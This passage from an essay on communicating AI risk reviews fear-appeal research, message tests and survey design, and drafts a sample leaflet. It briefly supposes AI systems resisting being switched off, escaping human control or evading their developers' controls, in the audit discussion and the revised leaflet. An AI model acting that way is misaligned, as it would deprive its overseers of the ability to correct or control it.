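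*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) criticises the habit of sorting AI's problems into near-term and long-term, because each label combines several properties. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), which summarises the paper, lists these as capabilities (how advanced the AI has to be), extremity (how severe the harm is), certainty (how sure anyone can be of it) and impact (when its consequences are felt). Biased hiring needs only current AI, and researchers can measure it. An AI takeover needs much more capable AI, would be far more severe, and may never happen. An engineered plague falls somewhere between them, since it could be catastrophic without any superintelligence, so it doesn't fit well into either category or into a slogan about "AI risk".

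The two kinds of risk also need different remedies. An inspector can audit a hiring tool for bias by comparing how it treats similar applicants from different groups, but that audit wouldn't show whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. If a message calls for "AI audits" to address both problems, readers may think that one inspection covers both, and a politician could satisfy them by requiring only the cheaper kind.

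This objection rules out linking the two dangers carelessly, but a writer can answer it by naming one specific measure and explaining how it would help with each. If she can't explain this in a sentence or two for both, she should describe the dangers side by side without linking them.

### Threat without a feasible action

A frightening message needs to include something people can do. Research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat, began with health. In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and colleagues at Yale gave students alarming material about tetanus and urged them to get a free injection. About 3 percent of those who got only the recommendation went, compared with about 28 percent of those who also got a map to the clinic and help planning a time to go. More gruesome material changed the students' attitudes but made little difference to whether they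 got the injection.

Kim Witte's 1992 *extended parallel process model* explains why this might happen. People first judge whether a threat is serious and could affect them. If so, they ask whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it. If they answer yes to both, they try to reduce the danger; otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting whoever brought it up.

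The warning about avoidance is easy to overstate. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals on average moved people in the intended direction, by 0.29 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread.) The messages worked better when they told people what to do, and the researchers identified no conditions in which they backfired. Most of this evidence concerns things like smoking and vaccination, where one person's action protects that person, and individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from superintelligence.

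Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply similar psychology to AI. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other topics and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. They also point out that three years of extinction warnings had not mobilised the public, which was a fair point in November 2025 but is less convincing since Coxon's post and the reaction in Congress.

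Fear with no outlet may lead to violence as well as avoidance. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because people had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anxiety into political action. A writer who tells millions of people that they may soon die should consider how unusual readers might react, even though one alleged attacker doesn't show how a typical reader will.

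When a message covers both kinds of risk, readers can often act more easily on the present harms. Someone who fears voice-cloning fraud can agree on a password with her family tonight. She can also write to a politician, join a campaign or vote to help prevent a catastrophe, but she will probably never know whether it helped. Readers may therefore take only the easier step and feel that they have dealt with AI. A test could detect this by recording which actions people take as well as how worried they are.

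### What tests of AI messages have found

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, ran some of the first tests. In December 2022 it surveyed 500 American and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

In April 2023 the Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items, showing each item to 50 people. Average concern rose by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after a Fox News video and by 1.5 after items from the *Economist* and CNN. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose most, by 11 percentage points, after an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*. It rose least, by about 4, after a written Fox News item and another *Time* article, which the Observatory's director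 co-wrote.

The Observatory also asked people, before and after each item, to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Afterwards, between about 30 and 52 percent mentioned AI for the first time or ranked it higher. That measures memory as much as belief, since they had just read about AI causing extinction. Before reading the items, the share who named AI unprompted grew from 6.9 percent in December 2022 to 12.3 percent in April 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. That is an increase of 78 percent, not the 178 percent the Observatory reports.

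Neither round had a comparison group that read something else. People who answer the same question twice within half an hour, with an alarming article in between, can easily guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The Observatory suspects that trusted outlets persuade more, and greater trust did tend to accompany larger effects. But the outlets also ran different stories, so the test can't separate the effect of the *Economist*'s reputation from the effect of its article.

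Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. They covered experts' fears, the way AI systems pursue goals literally, an analogy for superintelligence, and a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79 percent said their concern about catastrophic risks had increased. Wilson calls this finding definitive, but the study had no control group reading an unrelated text, participants reported their own change in concern, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average score, which is encouraging for a message built on Kasirzadeh's account, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

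Trippenbach and colleagues ran a larger test in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in every set. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

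This method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important. But it yields only relative scores. If all 18 messages left people unmoved, one of them would still rank first. The same person could become more worried about extinction, as the Observatory's readers did, and still prefer to hear about jobs, as these respondents did.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although such weapons could cause a catastrophe too. Perhaps people respond only to catastrophes they can picture. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that tense world affairs helped. Wording also matters, since one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The test included only three messages about existential risk, so it may partly have measured how good those three were. Each message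 covered a single theme, so the results can't show how a combined message would perform.

The best designed of these experiments are in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), though they aren't about AI risk. One, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding, and the other, with 894, was about cyberattacks on satellites. Participants were randomly assigned to write a story about their own lives after the policy failure, with an AI system suggesting details, to read an expert's story on the subject, or to write about something unrelated with the same system. The unrelated writing is a useful control because it shows how much of any effect comes from enjoying the tool.

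Compared with the unrelated writing, the personal story made the risk feel closer by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites. Support for action rose by 0.67 for satellites but only 0.10 for science funding, which could be chance. So a writer can make a danger feel personal without changing what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected less movement on science funding because it is more polarising. Fraud and extinction could differ in the same way, so a test of a combined message has to measure support for action on each.

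### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares studied a presentation and discussion much longer than a news item. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience did so for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

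About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the responses of 89 who did both. People estimated the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment by picking one of seven bands. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) chose the same band both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one.

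| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, since newcomers had the most to learn. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might have decided in hindsight that they had known very little, which alone would produce part of the pattern. The fall among "experts" comes from two people out of ten.

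The result may not hold for other audiences. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. About half of the audience isn't in the matched group, and people who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave without answering. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study. They disclose this, and the polling was anonymous, but both had a stake in the evening going well, and people who have just applauded a speaker may want to agree with him.

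There was no comparison group, no question about present harms and no later survey, so the rise may have faded within a week.

### An adequate test

A better test would randomly assign people to five groups. Four would read the same facts in the four arrangements, as far as each arrangement allows, and the fifth would read a text of similar length unrelated to AI. Half of the side-by-side group would read about catastrophe first and half about present harms first, because the order might matter as much as the content.

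Afterwards, everyone would rate their concern about specific harms of both kinds, such as voice-cloning fraud and loss of control over AI. They would then rank the harms or divide a sum of money between them. The researchers should repeat these questions about a month later without showing the message again.

They should also check what people understood. If a message mentions the AI researchers' median, they could ask whether the 10 percent is the share of researchers who expect extinction, the middle estimate of its probability, or the chance that it happens by 2030. If worry rises mostly among people who choose a wrong answer, it comes from misreading the message.

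The test needs far more people than most of those described above. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d=0.1$ this is about 1,570 per group, or 7,850 for all five. If a quarter of them don't return for the follow-up, the researchers must start with nearly 10,500. On a ten-point scale where the standard deviation is 2.5 points, 0.1 standard deviations is what would result if one person in four lowered their answer by a single point. That is small for an individual but would matter across a country.

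By the same formula, the earlier tests were too small to show much about which message works best. With 50 people per item, the Observatory had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two items only if the difference was about 0.56 standard deviations, roughly twice the average effect of a fear appeal. With 1,570 people per group, even a finding of no difference would be informative, because the margin of error would be only about 0.07 standard deviations.

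### A short message and its revision

Suppose that a charity drafts this for a leaflet:

> Experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will soon wipe out humanity. It is already stealing our jobs and our savings. The cause of both is greedy companies that nobody controls. Wake up before it's too late!

The draft doesn't say who the "experts" are. If the figure comes from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the charity has left out permanent disempowerment and added the word "soon" without support from the survey. It also hides the disagreement among the researchers. It blames AI for thefts that people commit, and a thief with a freely available model could carry on even if every AI company behaved well. Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies, so the line about greed would probably be popular, but that doesn't make it a good explanation. The last sentence is a fear appeal that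 doesn't tell readers what they can do about the danger.

A revision might read:

> Criminals are using AI to imitate people's voices and steal their savings. If a relative phones in trouble and asks for money, you can check by hanging up and calling the number you already have. Some researchers also fear that future AI could escape human control. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' middle estimate was a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. A quarter said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. The question set no deadline, and the answers were personal judgements. Requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could help with both dangers. Police could hear about new scams sooner, and governments could find out when a system had evaded its developers' controls. You can ask your representative to support such a rule.

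The revision links the two kinds of risk through one remedy and explains how that remedy would work in each case. However, it is more than three times as long as the first draft, so fewer people will finish it. It relies on one survey with a low response rate and leaves out the superforecasters' much lower estimate. It also predicts that a rule "could help", but a legislature might write that rule badly. If the charity needs a shorter text, it should drop the survey and say that researchers disagree widely about the risk. Quoting the 10 percent figure without saying which outcome it refers to and how much the estimates varied would bring back the worst problem of the first draft.

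Before printing a message like this, an editor could check several things:

- Does the text next to each probability give the outcome, the period (or the lack of one) and whose estimate it is?
- Is the estimate still current, and did the same people answer the question that the message describes?
- If the editor deletes everything about catastrophe, do the remaining sentences still help someone who is worried about fraud? If she deletes everything about fraud, does the warning about catastrophe still make sense?
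- Would removing the supposed shared cause actually reduce both dangers? Which harms would remain?
- Can an ordinary reader take the recommended action this week, and is there a plausible way for it to reduce the danger?
- Would a researcher who puts the risk at 0.1 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent both accept the message as accurate?
- After one reading, can somebody outside the field explain from memory what the percentage means?
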